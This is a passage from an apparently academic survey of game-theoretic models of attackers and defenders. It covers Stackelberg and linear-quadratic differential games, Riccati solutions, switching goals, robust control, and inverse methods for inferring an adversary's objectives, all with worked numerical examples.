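Megahed adds a second state for government work on education, jobs and social justice, and concludes that this work makes counter-terrorism more effective. In the equations, however, the second state directly affects only the payoffs, not the organisation's growth, so the conclusion comes mostly from outside the model.

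### Which side commits first

The next table adds the Stackelberg versions of the example, for an organisation with a starting strength of 30 and a growth rate of 5 per cent.

| Who commits first | Defender's effort | Attack intensity | Strength lost per year | Strength after ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither (Nash) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 36 |
| Organisation | 0.40 | 0.79 | 0.40 | 44 |
| Defender, if k = 45 | 0.63 | 1.26 | 1.26 | 33 |
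| Defender, if k = 90 | 1.59 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 39 |

When the organisation leads, both sides are more cautious than in the Nash equilibrium and the organisation ends up stronger. The 2019 review reports the same pattern.

When the defender leads, the result depends on k, the damage from attacks. *The refugee game*, by Faria, Novak and colleagues, summarises the 2010 finding as a more aggressive government and more cautious terrorists than in the Nash equilibrium, "for specific parameter values". In this example, that happens when k is above 60. Between 30 and 60, the defender makes less effort than in the Nash equilibrium and the organisation attacks more. Below 30 there is no equilibrium, because the defender always gains by relaxing further. Each extra attack then uses up some of the organisation's strength, and the defender values that loss more than it minds the damage. The model would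 need a different objective for a government that would not accept attacks as a way to exhaust its opponent.

The review describes the same three cases but reports that the organisation accumulates more resources in the middle one. With the power function used here, the organisation accumulates fewer, because the extra attacks use up more strength than the lighter pressure saves.

The review also concludes that each side benefits from acting first, since a leader gets a higher payoff than in the simultaneous game, but it doesn't compare leading with following. With k at 90, the defender's yearly loss in the example is 75 if neither side leads, 71 if the defender leads and 65 if the organisation leads, so the defender would prefer the organisation to lead. With k at 45, the defender does best by leading.

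### Incentives and recruitment

A defender can also get the advantage of following by announcing a rule instead of a fixed effort. In an incentive Stackelberg game, the leader's announced strategy depends on what the follower does. If the defender announces the rule u = v⁴, the organisation chooses an attack intensity of 0.79 and the defender's loss at k = 90 is again 65. The defender has no reason to break this promise, because the rule is the defender's best response. Announcing a response twice as strong, u = 2v⁴, would cut the loss to 61. But once attacks occurred, the defender would prefer the smaller effort, v⁴, so the organisation might not believe the threat.

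Behrens, Caulkins, Feichtinger and Tragler applied incentive strategies to terrorism in 2007, in a model where attacks and counter-attacks also affect recruitment. In the game of Novak, Feichtinger and Leitmann, fighting can only reduce the organisation's strength. If each unit of attack intensity in the simple example also attracts half a unit of new strength a year, attack intensity in the Nash equilibrium rises from 1 to 1.08 and the defender's effort rises from 1 to 1.35. The organisation's net loss of strength still falls from 1 to 0.81.

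Counter-attacks that help recruitment put a limit on useful effort. In the model with only a defender, suppose effort also creates γu² units of new strength a year. The best effort becomes

u = βλ ÷ (1 + 2γλ)

With γ = 0.01 and the earlier figures, the effort is 1.4 when g is 5 per cent and 2.2 when g is 7.5 per cent, compared with 2 and 4 without the backlash. It never exceeds 5, however high the shadow price, because any effort beyond that strengthens the organisation. γ therefore matters as much as the growth rate, and the defender has to estimate both.

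The 2019 review describes a model with this kind of backlash, in which attacks provoke excessive responses that help the organisation recover and attack again. The cycle does not occur if the organisation cares enough about building up resources and little enough about attacks, so the review suggests that governments try to steer such organisations towards political goals. In the example without recruitment effects, halving the organisation's weight on attacks, b, cuts attack intensity from 1 to 0.79 and the yearly loss of strength from 1 to 0.40. The organisation is then less violent but grows faster, so whether the defender gains depends on how much harm a strong organisation does at that lower level of violence.

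The weight b is constant in these games. A linear-state game can also include a weight that changes on a known schedule, for example around an election. But if the organisation cared more about attacks as it became stronger, the term bv would become a product of strength and attack intensity, so the game would no longer be linear-state. The organisation's best attack intensity would then generally depend on its strength.

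## Linear-quadratic games

In a linear-quadratic game, harm rises with the square of the state, and a player's best effort is proportional to the state. The multiplier, called the gain, measures how strongly the player responds to it.

Here the state x measures how far attacks have pushed a system from normal working, such as the shortfall in supply from a power network. The attacker's effort v increases the disruption and the defender's effort u reduces it, so u is normally negative:

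dx/dt = ax + bu + dv

The coefficient a gives the rate at which disruption grows or fades by itself, and b and d measure how effective the two efforts are. The defender wants to minimise, and the attacker to maximise,

J = ∫ (qx² + ru² − γv²) dt + Kx(T)²

where the integral runs from now to the end of the game at time T. The first term is the damage, ru² is the defender's cost of effort and Kx(T)² is the harm from any disruption left at the end. The attacker's effort costs it γv². A lower γ therefore describes an attacker who cares more about damage relative to its own costs. Bernhard (2015), in *Linear Quadratic Zero-Sum Two-Person Differential Games*, traces these games to work by Ho, Bryson and Baron on pursuit and evasion.

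### The Riccati equation

Suppose that J equals P(t)x² when both sides play as well as they can from time t onwards. Over any short interval, the running payoff and the change in this value must then add up to zero:

0 = min over u, max over v, of [qx² + ru² − γv² + 2Px(ax + bu + dv) + (dP/dt)x²]

Apart from the last term, this is the Hamiltonian of the previous section, with 2Px as the shadow price. No term multiplies u by v, so the order of the minimum and the maximum does not matter. Setting the derivatives with respect to u and v to zero gives the two feedback rules:

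u = −(b/r)Px and v = (d/γ)Px

Putting these back into the equation and dividing by x² leaves the Riccati equation:

−dP/dt = q + 2aP − (b²/r − d²/γ)P², with P(T) = K

The analyst solves the equation for P backwards from the end of the game. With several state variables, P becomes a matrix but the equation keeps the same form, so the method still works for large systems.

The equation in Nguyen's thesis should have a minus sign in front of dP/dt, as in Bernhard's version. The error matters in any game with a fixed end. With a = 0, K = 0, γ = 4 and the other coefficients equal to 1, the correct value of P with one unit of time left is 0.81. The misprinted equation gives −0.81, which would make the defender's rule increase the disruption. In a game without end, dP/dt is zero, so the error has no effect. The thesis also calls the solution an open-loop equilibrium, although both rules respond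 to the current state.

### An attacker whose goal changes

The simplest example has dx/dt = u + v and a running payoff of x² + u² − γv², with no end date. Setting dP/dt to zero gives

1 − (1 − 1/γ)P² = 0, so P² = 1 ÷ (1 − 1/γ)

for any γ above 1. The defender's rule is u = −Px, so P is both the defender's gain and the value of the game per unit of x². It is 1.155 at γ = 4 and 2 at γ = 4/3. When both sides follow their rules, disruption shrinks at a rate of 1/P. If time runs in months, it halves in 0.8 months at γ = 4 and in 1.4 months at γ = 4/3.

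Now suppose an event triples the weight that the attacker puts on damage and on the defender's costs, relative to its own effort. This lowers γ from 4 to 4/3. To find the effect on a defender who does not adjust, let the defender use any fixed rule u = −kx. The attacker then faces dx/dt = −kx + v and a running payoff of (1 + k²)x² − γv². If its best total is Sx², the same reasoning as before gives v = Sx/γ and

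S²/γ − 2kS + 1 + k² = 0, so S = γ[k − √(k² − (1 + k²)/γ)]

We use the smaller root because disruption grows without bound under the larger one. The square root is real only if k² is at least 1/(γ − 1). The next table gives the attacker's best payoff as a multiple of the initial x².

| Defender's gain k | Payoff at γ = 4 | Payoff at γ = 4/3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.155 | 1.155 | Unbounded |
| 1.5 | 1.204 | Unbounded |
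| 1.75 | 1.277 | 2.167 |
| 2 | 1.367 | 2.000 |
| 2.5 | 1.574 | 2.131 |

A defender who keeps the gain of 2 against the less determined attacker concedes a payoff of 1.367 instead of 1.155, or 18 per cent more. A defender who keeps the gain of 1.155 against the more determined attacker concedes an unbounded payoff. The attacker can choose v = 1.155x, which cancels the defence and holds the disruption constant. Each month it then receives x² + 1.333x² and incurs a cost of (4/3) × 1.333x², for a net payoff of 0.556x² per month indefinitely.

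The two mistakes differ so much because excess effort is temporary. A strong defence soon reduces the disruption, and the defender's effort falls with it. But too weak a defence lets the attacker keep a profitable position indefinitely.

The margin for error also shrinks as the attacker becomes more determined. The best gain is √γ times the lowest gain that keeps the payoff finite, so it is twice the minimum at γ = 4 but only 15 per cent above it at γ = 4/3. The best gain at γ = 4 is 1.155, which keeps the payoff finite as long as γ stays above 1.75, so the defender has considerable room if the attacker's goal changes. The best gain at γ = 4/3 is 2, which fails if γ falls below 1.25.

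The defender may also notice the change late. Suppose the defender keeps a gain of 1.155 after γ falls to 4/3 and later switches to 2. Solving the attacker's equation backwards from the switch gives a payoff of 2.45x² for a delay of half a month and 3.40x² for a delay of one month. If the delay exceeds 1.67 months, the payoff is unbounded even though the defender will eventually correct the mistake. Damage and the cost of effort both rise with the square of the scale, so an attacker with a profitable plan can quadruple its profit by doubling the plan's scale, and the model sets no limit on how many times it can do this.

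The zero-sum payoff also understates the defender's loss, because it subtracts the attacker's effort. A real defender recovers nothing when the attacker spends more. Counting only damage and defensive effort, the loss in the zero-sum solution is 1.35x² at γ = 4 and 5x² at γ = 4/3, whereas the formula gives 1.155x² and 2x². A defender who commits to a fixed gain and wants to minimise this actual loss should choose 1.29 at γ = 4 and 2.65 at γ = 4/3. Raising the gain to 2.65 reduces the loss at γ = 4/3 from 5x² to 4x².

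### Conditions for a solution

With a fixed end date and no final penalty, the defender's gain in the simple example starts near its long-run value and falls to zero at the end. At γ = 4 the long-run value is 1.155, and the gain is within 1 per cent of it while more than 3.1 months remain. *Turnpike properties for zero-sum stochastic linear quadratic differential games* (2025) proves a similar result for a wider class of games with random shocks and changing conditions. An analyst can therefore often use the simpler infinite-horizon rule for most of a long contest.

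If γ is 1 or less, P grows without limit as the horizon lengthens. At γ = 0.5 it becomes infinite after 1.57 months, and no defensive rule can bound the attacker's payoff in a longer game. More generally, Bernhard shows that a feedback equilibrium exists if the Riccati equation has a solution over the whole horizon. In exceptional cases, an equilibrium can exist even if P becomes infinite at some isolated points.

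An open-loop equilibrium needs more. Bernhard's condition for it is that a second Riccati equation, without the term for the defender's response, also has a solution. In the example this is

−dP*/dt = 1 + P*²/γ

and its solution becomes infinite after π√γ/2 months. At γ = 4, open-loop equilibrium is therefore impossible in games longer than about 3.14 months, although the feedback equilibrium exists for any length. A defender who has fixed a schedule of effort cannot respond when the attacker pushes the disruption beyond the expected path. The attacker loses nothing by committing first. Bernhard shows that a fixed schedule of attacks and a defender who uses feedback form an equilibrium whenever the first Riccati equation has a solution. Zhang, Deng and Xi give an example in which the game has a finite value only when the maximising player commits first.

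Mageirou (1976), in *Values and strategies for infinite time linear quadratic games*, showed that in games without an end, the Riccati solution can give the correct value without giving both players equilibrium strategies. The example with γ = 4/3 has this problem. The attacker's rule is v = 1.5x, and a defender who expected the attacker to follow it forever would do nothing. Disruption would then grow, but the attacker's costs would grow faster, and the zero-sum payoff credits those costs to the defender. The same problem arises whenever γ is between 1 and 2.

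The defender's rule still limits the payoff to 2x², so it remains a sound defence. Mageirou used the equation for a game that ends to construct attacker strategies that come arbitrarily close to the value. The two simple rules also form an equilibrium if both players must eventually bring x back to zero. *Linear Quadratic Stochastic Two-Person Zero-Sum Differential Games in an Infinite Horizon* (Sun, Yong and Zhang, 2014) similarly ties the existence of feedback equilibria to a Riccati solution that meets a stability condition.

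### Players whose interests are not exactly opposed

A more realistic defender would minimise the total of x² + u², and the attacker would maximise the total of x² − γv². Neither objective includes the other player's control effort, so the game is no longer zero-sum. Starr observed in 1969 that in such games it is "no longer obvious what should be demanded of a 'solution'". The choice between fixed plans and feedback rules now affects the outcome even when an equilibrium exists for each.

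In the next example, γ is 4/3 and disruption fades by itself, so dx/dt = −x + u + v. In a game that never ends, the attacker would have no best reply to a fixed plan without this fading. The table gives the players' efforts as multiples of the current x and the defender's loss as a multiple of the starting x².

| Equilibrium | Defensive effort | Attack effort | Defender's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
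| Open-loop | 0.472 | 0.354 | 0.547 |
| Feedback | 0.509 | 0.273 | 0.509 |

With feedback, the attacker attacks less because it knows that any extra disruption will provoke more defensive effort, which will remove part of the gain. The defender works harder because reducing the disruption also reduces the attacker's future effort. Neither effect exists if both sides have fixed their schedules.

The open-loop efforts are the same as in the zero-sum game because adding a term that depends only on the opponent's effort does not change a player's best plan if that effort follows a fixed schedule, as Başar, Haurie and Zaccour (2018) explain in *Nonzero-Sum Differential Games*. With feedback, the added term does change the best plan, because the player can influence the opponent's effort through the state.

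Sun and Yong (2016), in *Linear Quadratic Stochastic Two-Person Nonzero-Sum Differential Games*, proved that open-loop and feedback equilibria generally lead to different outcomes, but lead to the same outcome in zero-sum games where both exist. Feedback rules are also more robust. If an accident doubles x, both players' feedback efforts double and still form an equilibrium, while the open-loop schedules stay the same.

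Each player in a non-zero-sum game has its own Riccati equation, which includes the other player's gain, so the analyst has to solve the equations together. They may have several solutions. *Algorithms for computing Nash equilibria in deterministic LQ games* (Engwerda, 2007) gives an example with two players who both want x to be zero. They could be two agencies protecting one network, with x as the level of disruption. Disruption grows at a rate of 3 if neither agency acts, and each agency's effort counts double.

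That game has three feedback equilibria. Both agencies can use a gain of 1.46, at a cost of 0.73x² each, or either one can use a gain of 2 while the other uses 1, at costs of x² and 0.5x² respectively. The model does not determine which agency will bear the higher cost. Engwerda knew of no algorithm that would find every equilibrium in games with several state variables, so an analyst who computes one solution may overlook others.

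### Goals that switch with events

The change from γ = 4 to γ = 4/3 in the earlier example was a surprise, but the defender can prepare for such changes if they happen at known average rates. The standard model is a Markov chain, in which the chance of moving to another condition depends only on the present one. In *Open-loop and closed-loop solvabilities for zero-sum stochastic linear quadratic differential games*, Wu, Li and Zhang (2024) let all the game's coefficients, including the players' weights, switch in this way.

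Each condition i has its own value Pᵢx². When the game switches from i to j, the value changes from Pᵢx² to Pⱼx². If such switches occur at rate πᵢⱼ, the equation for condition i becomes

−dPᵢ/dt = qᵢ + 2aPᵢ − (b²/r − d²/γᵢ)Pᵢ² + the sum over j of πᵢⱼ(Pⱼ − Pᵢ)

These are Riccati equations, coupled because each one contains the values for the other conditions. Wu and colleagues proved that the equations have a solution if the payoff is strictly convex in the defender's plan and strictly concave in the attacker's, by a margin that applies in every condition. Roughly, this requires that each player's costs eventually outweigh the gains from increasing its own effort.

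In the simple example, let the attacker be calm when γ = 4 and aroused when γ = 4/3, and switch between the two states at the same rate in both directions. Setting the time derivatives to zero gives the defender these gains.

| Switches per month | Gain when calm | Gain when aroused |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.155 | 2.000 |
| 0.1 | 1.196 | 1.926 |
| 0.5 | 1.283 | 1.750 |
| 5 | 1.391 | 1.481 |

The defender works harder in calm periods because any leftover disruption would do more harm if the attacker became aroused. In aroused periods the defender can make slightly less effort, since the attacker may soon calm down. With very rapid switching, both gains approach 1.414, the gain for an attacker with a constant γ of 2.

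A short period of extreme determination need not make defence impossible. An attacker with a constant γ of 0.8 could obtain an unbounded payoff in a long enough game. But if γ is normally 4, falls to 0.8 after an average of two months of calm, and stays there for an average of a quarter of a month, the equations have a solution, with gains of 1.27 and 1.70. If the aroused periods last half a month on average, there is no solution. The defender therefore needs to know how long the attacker's anger lasts as well as how strong it is.

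In this model, both players see every switch and neither can cause one, so it excludes the case in which the defender's actions provoke the attacker. If the switching rate rose with defensive effort, the equation would contain a product of u and x², and the value would no longer be a simple multiple of x². *Perturbation of linear quadratic systems with jump parameters and hybrid controls* considers a game that still leads to coupled quadratic equations, but one player controls only the continuous state and the other controls only the switching rate.

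### Defence against an unknown opponent

All these rules require the defender to know γ. Robust control avoids this by treating the opponent as a disturbance and guaranteeing an outcome against the worst disturbance. Bernhard links this approach to the zero-sum game. The defender chooses a number γ and looks for a rule that keeps the loss below γ times the total squared disturbance. The equations are the same as in the zero-sum game, but γ is now a standard the defender sets rather than a fact about the attacker. *H∞-Control of Markovian Jump Systems and Solutions to Associated Piecewise-Deterministic Differential Games* (Pan and Başar, 1995) treats the version with switching conditions.

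A strategy that guards against every disturbance can perform poorly if the opponent is mild. *A Set-Theoretic Robust Control Approach for Linear Quadratic Games with Unknown Counterparts* (Bianchin, Lefringhausen and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that, as the game proceeds, narrows down how its opponent might be behaving. The agent knows its own cost function and its own effect on the system, but not the opponent's cost function, decision rule or effect on the system. It assumes that the opponent follows a fixed linear rule, and that any deviations from that rule and any outside shocks stay within known limits.

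The method keeps the set of all opponent rules that fit the observations so far. Suppose the opponent's push is mx plus a disturbance between −0.1 and 0.1, where x is the state. If the defender observes a push of 0.3 when x is 1, m must be between 0.2 and 0.4. A push of 0.5 when x is 2 then narrows the range to between 0.2 and 0.3. With several state variables, the possible rules form a many-sided region, and each observation removes part of it. At regular intervals, the defender computes a new gain that keeps the system stable against every rule in the region. The defender only has to check the corners, because a gain that passes a common stability test at every corner also passes it everywhere inside.

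Bianchin and colleagues proved that if the observations are varied enough, the region shrinks to a limited size and the agent's rule comes close to a Nash equilibrium strategy. How close depends on the size of the disturbances. They simulated a robot helping a person to move an object, with the person as the unknown opponent. The robot's two gains settled at 14.10 and 12.52, compared with equilibrium values of 13.81 and 12.05. In another test, with only six observations, a rule based on the average estimate of the person's behaviour became unstable in one of four extreme cases, while the robust rule remained stable in all of them.

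The method is less suited to an attacker whose goal changes. In the zero-sum example, the attacker's multiplier m rises from 0.29 to 1.5 when γ falls from 4 to 4/3 and both sides adjust. A defender who had already narrowed m to between 0.2 and 0.3 would have excluded the new rule, and the algorithm cannot restore it because it only removes possibilities. Soon no rule would fit both the old and new observations, which the defender could use as a signal to start again.

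Stability is also a weaker guarantee than a limit on the attacker's payoff. The gain of 1.155 is stable against any fixed m below 1.155, but the attacker's payoff grows without bound as m approaches 1.155. An attacker who knew about the method could behave mildly while the defender was learning, then become more aggressive.

### Budgets, indivisible targets and sudden attacks

The payoffs are unbounded because the attacker's effort is unlimited. Suppose instead that the total of v² over time cannot exceed E, and that x starts at zero. An attacker who holds x steady needs v = kx, so each unit of v² adds 1 + 1/k² to the defender's loss from damage and effort, and no other plan adds more. The defender can then lose at most 1.75E with a gain of 1.155 and 1.25E with a gain of 2. Keeping the lower gain is still the worse choice, but it now raises the maximum loss by 40 per cent.

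The rule u = −2x also doesn't account for how much effort the defender can supply. It requires 20 units when x is 10. If the defender can supply at most 5 units, an attacker who can sustain 6 will increase the disruption without limit.

Another assumption that often fails is that effort is divisible. A defender cannot split one monitoring device between two computers. *Centrality-based Security Allocation in Networked Control Systems* (Nguyen, Hertzberg and Teixeira, 2026) keeps the linear dynamics and quadratic damage but gives the defender a whole number of nodes to monitor. The attacker chooses which nodes to corrupt, has limited total effort, and must keep the disturbance at every monitored node below an alarm threshold.

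The defender cannot use a Riccati equation to choose which nodes to monitor. With 50 nodes and five monitors, there are more than two million possible placements, and the defender has to consider the worst attack against each. Nguyen and colleagues formulate the exact problem as an optimisation with yes-or-no variables. They also test a shortcut that puts the monitors on the most connected or central nodes. In their simulated networks, the shortcut was much faster and the loss of protection was acceptable.

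The feedback rules also allow effort to change sign. This does not matter in the simple example, where x starts above zero and never crosses it. But if a random shock pushes x below zero, the attacker pushes it down further and the defender pushes it up. That makes sense for a voltage, which can be too high or too low, but not for the strength of an organisation. Requiring efforts to be non-negative changes the mathematics. In *Multidimensional indefinite stochastic Riccati equations and zero-sum stochastic linear-quadratic differential games*, Zhang and Xu (2023) needed a new kind of Riccati equation to solve investment games in which players cannot hold negative amounts of some or all assets.

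The model is least suited to attacks that occur as separate events. Under the rule v = Px/γ, the attacker makes no effort when x is zero, so it never launches a first attack on an undisturbed system. The solution describes a contest already under way, in which the attack weakens smoothly as the defender gains control.

An analyst can model sudden attacks as random jumps in x. Suppose attacks arrive once every five months on average, each adds 2 to the disruption, and there is no continuous attack. To minimise the long-run average of x² + u², the defender should use u = −(x + 0.4), where 0.4 is the average disruption that attacks add per month. Between attacks, this rule moves x towards −0.4. This is sensible if negative disruption represents spare capacity, because the defender is then building a reserve. If x cannot fall below zero, the rule is wrong and the analyst has to solve the problem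 with that constraint included.

The timing of these jumps is also random, whereas a real attacker chooses when to strike, and minimising the average cost ignores the difference between frequent small losses and a rare disaster. In *A Class of Mean-Risk Decisions for Noncooperative Games and Distributed Controls*, Pham and Gubar let each player consider the variance and other features of the cost distribution as well as the average. Each player must then assign a weight to each feature, which adds more unknowns to the attacker's goals.

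## Inferring an attacker's goals from observed actions

The games described so far predict players' actions from their objectives. An inverse game infers the objectives that would have produced the observed actions, given a model of how players choose. This method does not depend on statements or expert opinion, but the attacker's behaviour can also mislead an observer.

### Choosing between two candidate goals

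If attackers always took their best option, one attack on the wrong target would rule out a candidate goal. Analysts usually allow for mistakes with the logit model, in which an attacker with two options attacks target i with probability

P(i) = exp(λUᵢ) ÷ [exp(λU₁) + exp(λU₂)]

Uᵢ is the attacker's expected gain from target i, and λ measures how consistently the attacker picks the better option. In the earlier two-target game, a contrary attacker values the targets at 4 and 8, and a like-minded attacker values them at 10 and 6. If the guard spends half the time at each target, the contrary attacker expects to gain 2 from target 1 and 4 from target 2, while the like-minded attacker expects to gain 5 from target 1 and 3 from target 2. With λ = 0.5, each attacker strikes its preferred target with probability 0.73 and the other with probability 0.27.

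The likelihood of a goal is the probability that an attacker with that goal would have produced the observed attacks. Suppose the defender sees three attacks on target 2 and one on target 1, all by the same attacker. If the attacks are independent, the likelihoods are

contrary: 0.73³ × 0.27 = 0.105

like-minded: 0.27³ × 0.73 = 0.014

Bayes' rule combines these with q, the prior probability that the attacker is contrary:

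new q = q × 0.105 ÷ [q × 0.105 + (1 − q) × 0.014]

Starting from q = 0.5, the four attacks raise the probability to 0.88.

How much the defender learns from an attack depends on the defence. If the guard never left target 1, the contrary attacker would strike target 2 with probability 0.98 and the like-minded attacker with probability 0.95, so one attack there would raise q only from 0.5 to 0.51.

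An attacker's mistakes can help the observer, because an attacker that does not always choose its favourite option also reveals how close the others come. Wu, Fang and colleagues (2022) proved in *Inverse Game Theory for Stackelberg Games* that a defender with m possible actions can recover all the payoff differences that affect the attacker's choices if it knows the attacker's choice probabilities under m suitably varied defences. A real defender sees only individual attacks and has to estimate the probabilities from them. When Wu and colleagues compared games of different sizes, they simulated 10 million responses in each. They used synthetic games because they could not get data from security agencies.

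### Why several goals can fit the same actions

Multiplying all of an attacker's payoffs by the same positive number does not change which option is best. In the logit model, choices depend only on the product λU, so doubling every payoff U has the same effect as doubling λ, which measures how consistently the attacker chooses the better option. Wu and colleagues treat λ as known and cite experiments that put it between 4 and 16 for payoffs on a scale from 0 to 1. An analyst who knew only that range would be uncertain about the payoff differences by a factor of four. Adding the same amount to every option's payoff also leaves the attacker's choices unchanged, so an analyst with a record of only attacks cannot tell whether the attacker would sometimes prefer not to attack.

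A more basic problem is whether the attacker is pursuing any fixed goal. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (Krishnamurthy, 2025) describes a test from economics for contradictory choices. Suppose an attacker has a budget of 10 to spend on effort against two targets. When effort costs 1 per unit at target 1 and 2 at target 2, the attacker buys 2 units for target 1 and 4 for target 2. When the defender reverses the costs, the attacker buys 4 and 2. Each time, the other combination would have cost only 8, so no fixed goal under which more effort is always better explains both choices. Either the goal changed or the attacker was not maximising anything. If the choices pass the test, many utility functions still fit them, including any increasing transformation of one that fits.

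Differences in information or capability can also look like differences in goals. The table shows three attackers facing a guard who spends half the time at each target.

| Attacker | Expected gain from target 1 | Expected gain from target 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Contrary | 2 | 4 |
| Like-minded, but believes the guard is at target 1 75% of the time | 2.5 | 4.5 |
| Like-minded, but able to carry out only a fifth of attacks on target 1 | 1 | 3 |

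The difference between the two gains is 2 for all three attackers, so the logit model gives them the same choice probabilities. The defender could not tell them apart under this defence, however many attacks it observed. If the guard spent only 20 per cent of the time at target 1, the contrary attacker would strike it 69 per cent of the time and the less capable attacker 55 per cent. The misinformed attacker would still strike it 27 per cent of the time if its belief did not change.

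A model that accurately predicts attacks under the present defence can still recommend the wrong new defence. *Learning Adversary Behavior in Security Games* (2015) explains theoretically why accurate prediction is not enough to find the best defence. *Solution Sets for Inverse Infinite-Horizon Linear-Quadratic Descriptor Differential Games* (2026) finds that constraints on how a system can move may enlarge the set of objectives that fit the observed behaviour. An observer who ignores such constraints may conclude that the attacker did not want to do something it was unable to do.

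Linear-quadratic games have the same problem. In the earlier zero-sum example with γ = 4, the defender's rule was u = −1.155x and the attacker's was v = 0.289x. Suppose an observer knows both rules and thinks the attacker is maximising the total of qx² + su² − γv², where q is its weight on damage and s its weight on making the defender spend effort. If the rules are u = −kx and v = mx, they are consistent with any weights for which

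(q + sk²) ÷ γ = m(2k − m)

With γ fixed at 4, this becomes q + 1.33s = 2.33. The true weights, q = s = 1, satisfy it. An attacker who cares only about damage (q = 2.33, s = 0) and one who wants only to exhaust the defender (q = 0, s = 1.75) would both act identically to the true attacker. But if the defender raised its gain to 2, the best multiplier m would fall to 0.15 for the attacker who wants damage and rise to 0.5 for the one who wants to exhaust the defender.

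Günther, Handwerker and colleagues (2026) describe the complete set of weights that fit an observed equilibrium in games with several players and random disturbances (*Infinite-Horizon Inverse Linear-Quadratic Differential Games with State- and Control-Dependent Noise*). They assume the observer knows how the system responds to each player, and they checked the results numerically.

A defender who varies its defence only slightly may be able to identify an attacker's goals in theory but not in practice. In *What Variation Identifies Payoffs in a Dynamic Game?*, Liu and Lin (2026) study firms choosing whether to enter a market, and show that measuring how a firm's payoff depends on one rival's action takes roughly 100 times as much data if the rival's behaviour varies a tenth as much. In their 2,204 quarterly observations of American airline routes, the rival, Southwest, was active 95.4 per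 cent of the time, so the data contained little variation. Even the best-measured effect of the rival on payoffs had an uncertainty interval of 52.7 units, compared with a range of 8.9 in the observed behaviour. Narrowing the interval to that range would take about 35 times as much information. A defender who rarely changes its defence has the same difficulty learning how an attacker's payoffs depend on it.

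### A Bayesian method for continuous games

*Online Bayesian Learning of Agent Behavior in Differential Games* (Bianchin, Lefringhausen and Hirche, 2026) estimates objectives while a game is in progress. At each sampling time, the observer records the state, its rate of change and both players' actions. The observer also needs to know how those actions affect the state.

If a player acts optimally, its current cost and the rate of change of its expected future cost add up to zero. Bianchin and colleagues write both costs as weighted sums of known functions, such as squares and products of the state variables. Each sample then gives linear equations in the unknown weights, with an error term for noise and imperfect play. They fix one of the weights on the player's own effort to remove the ambiguity of scale.

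The observer starts with a normal distribution over the weights and revises it after every sample. With one unknown weight that the observer can measure directly, the update is

new estimate = old estimate + K × (measurement − old estimate)

K = variance of the estimate ÷ (variance of the estimate + variance of the noise)

For example, suppose the first estimate is 1 with a variance of 1, and a measurement of 2 arrives with a noise variance of 3. Then K is 0.25, the estimate rises to 1.25 and its variance falls to 0.75.

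The linear-quadratic test simulated a game with four state variables and two players, each with two controls. The estimates of player 1's weights converged to the true values as data accumulated. In a separate forecast, Bianchin and colleagues used only the first 30 samples to simulate 10,000 possible continuations of the game. The average prediction closely followed player 1's true actions. They also calculated, with 99 per cent confidence, that a path drawn from the estimated distribution had at most a 5.31 per cent chance of leaving the forecast range.

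That guarantee covers only paths generated by the model, not the actions of a real opponent, whom the model might describe badly. The test also favoured the method, because the starting estimate came from the same distribution as the true weights. In a second simulation, with nonlinear dynamics and one state variable, the estimates after 500 updates were accurate for states the system had visited and uncertain elsewhere.

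The method assumes that goals stay fixed during an interaction. In the one-weight example, K falls to 0.03 after 30 measurements. If the true weight then changed, the observer would need another 33 measurements to move the estimate halfway to the new value. Bianchin and colleagues suggest modeling the weights as drifting at random, which would keep K from shrinking so far. *Identifying Time-varying Costs in Finite-horizon Linear Quadratic Gaussian Games* (2025) addresses costs that change over time.

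### Choosing actions that reveal intent

A defender can also choose its own actions to make the opponent's goal easier to infer. *Strategic Inference in Stackelberg Games* (Hu, Ralston and colleagues, 2025) describes a game in which a leader moves along a path and a follower tries to track M times that path, where M is a hidden number that represents the follower's intent. If the leader stays near zero, the follower does too, whatever M is. Larger movements reveal more about M but may take the leader away from its own task.

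After seeing the follower's path, the leader estimates M by choosing the value that makes that path most likely. This estimate is right on average. When planning its movements, the leader weighs the penalty for departing from its task against Fisher information, which measures how much the follower's path is expected to reveal about M.

In the simulations, information fell from 0.146 to 0.001 as the weight on the task rose from half the weight on information to 100 times that weight. The standard error of the estimate is at least one divided by the square root of the information. Even with information at 0.146, the standard error is at least 2.6. The true M was 1, so a single interaction gives a very imprecise estimate of it. Hu and colleagues also simulated 30 successive interactions, in which stronger incentives to gather information reduced the error by several orders of magnitude. A leader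 that ignored information still had a large error after all 30.

The follower in this model randomises its actions to hide its intent, but the randomness averages out in continuous time and hides nothing. The follower also doesn't know that the leader is trying to learn M. The leader doesn't know how strongly the follower prefers to randomise, but that preference doesn't affect the follower's path. The leader also doesn't know the size of the random disturbances at first, but can work it out by watching the path continuously. It knows the rest of the follower's costs and dynamics from the start. These assumptions make the leader's task much easier than a real defender's.

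How much a defender should value information depends on what they would do with it. In the two-target game, if attackers never make mistakes, guarding each target half the time reveals the attacker's type after one attack, because the two types strike different targets. The next table compares this probe with the plan that has the lowest expected loss in a single round.

| Probability that the attacker is contrary | Extra loss from the probe | Saving in each later round |
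|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.875 |
| 0.1 | 1.05 | 0.175 |

The defender makes up the loss from the probe after one later round in the first case and after six in the second. If the probability is above 0.625, the defender needs no probe, because its best plan for a single round already makes the two types choose different targets.

This benefit disappears if the attacker knows that the defender is learning. A contrary attacker can strike target 1 during the probe, giving up a gain of 2. The defender then takes it for a like-minded attacker and guards target 1 with probability 0.625 instead of one third, which raises the contrary attacker's gain from target 2 from 2.67 to 5 in every later round. This increase of 2.33 exceeds the 2 given up, so the attacker comes out ahead after one such round. The deception can also go undetected when the attacker switches to target 2, because a like-minded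 attacker would be indifferent between the targets at 0.625.

In *Manipulating a Learning Defender and Ways to Counteract*, Gan, Guo and colleagues (2019) found that an attacker who responds untruthfully normally leads the defender to the plan with the smallest worst-case loss, as in the example. The defender could have found that plan without learning anything about the attacker. They propose that the defender commit in advance to a policy that specifies a defence for each thing it might learn and takes into account the attacker's incentive to lie. In their tests, this did significantly better than ignoring the manipulation.

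An opponent can also hide its goal without imitating anyone in particular. Krishnamurthy describes how a radar can make slightly worse choices that barely pass the test for consistent goals, which makes an observer less confident in any estimate of its utility. Numerical examples suggest that the radar can hide its utility well with only a small loss in performance.

### Errors about foresight and shared knowledge

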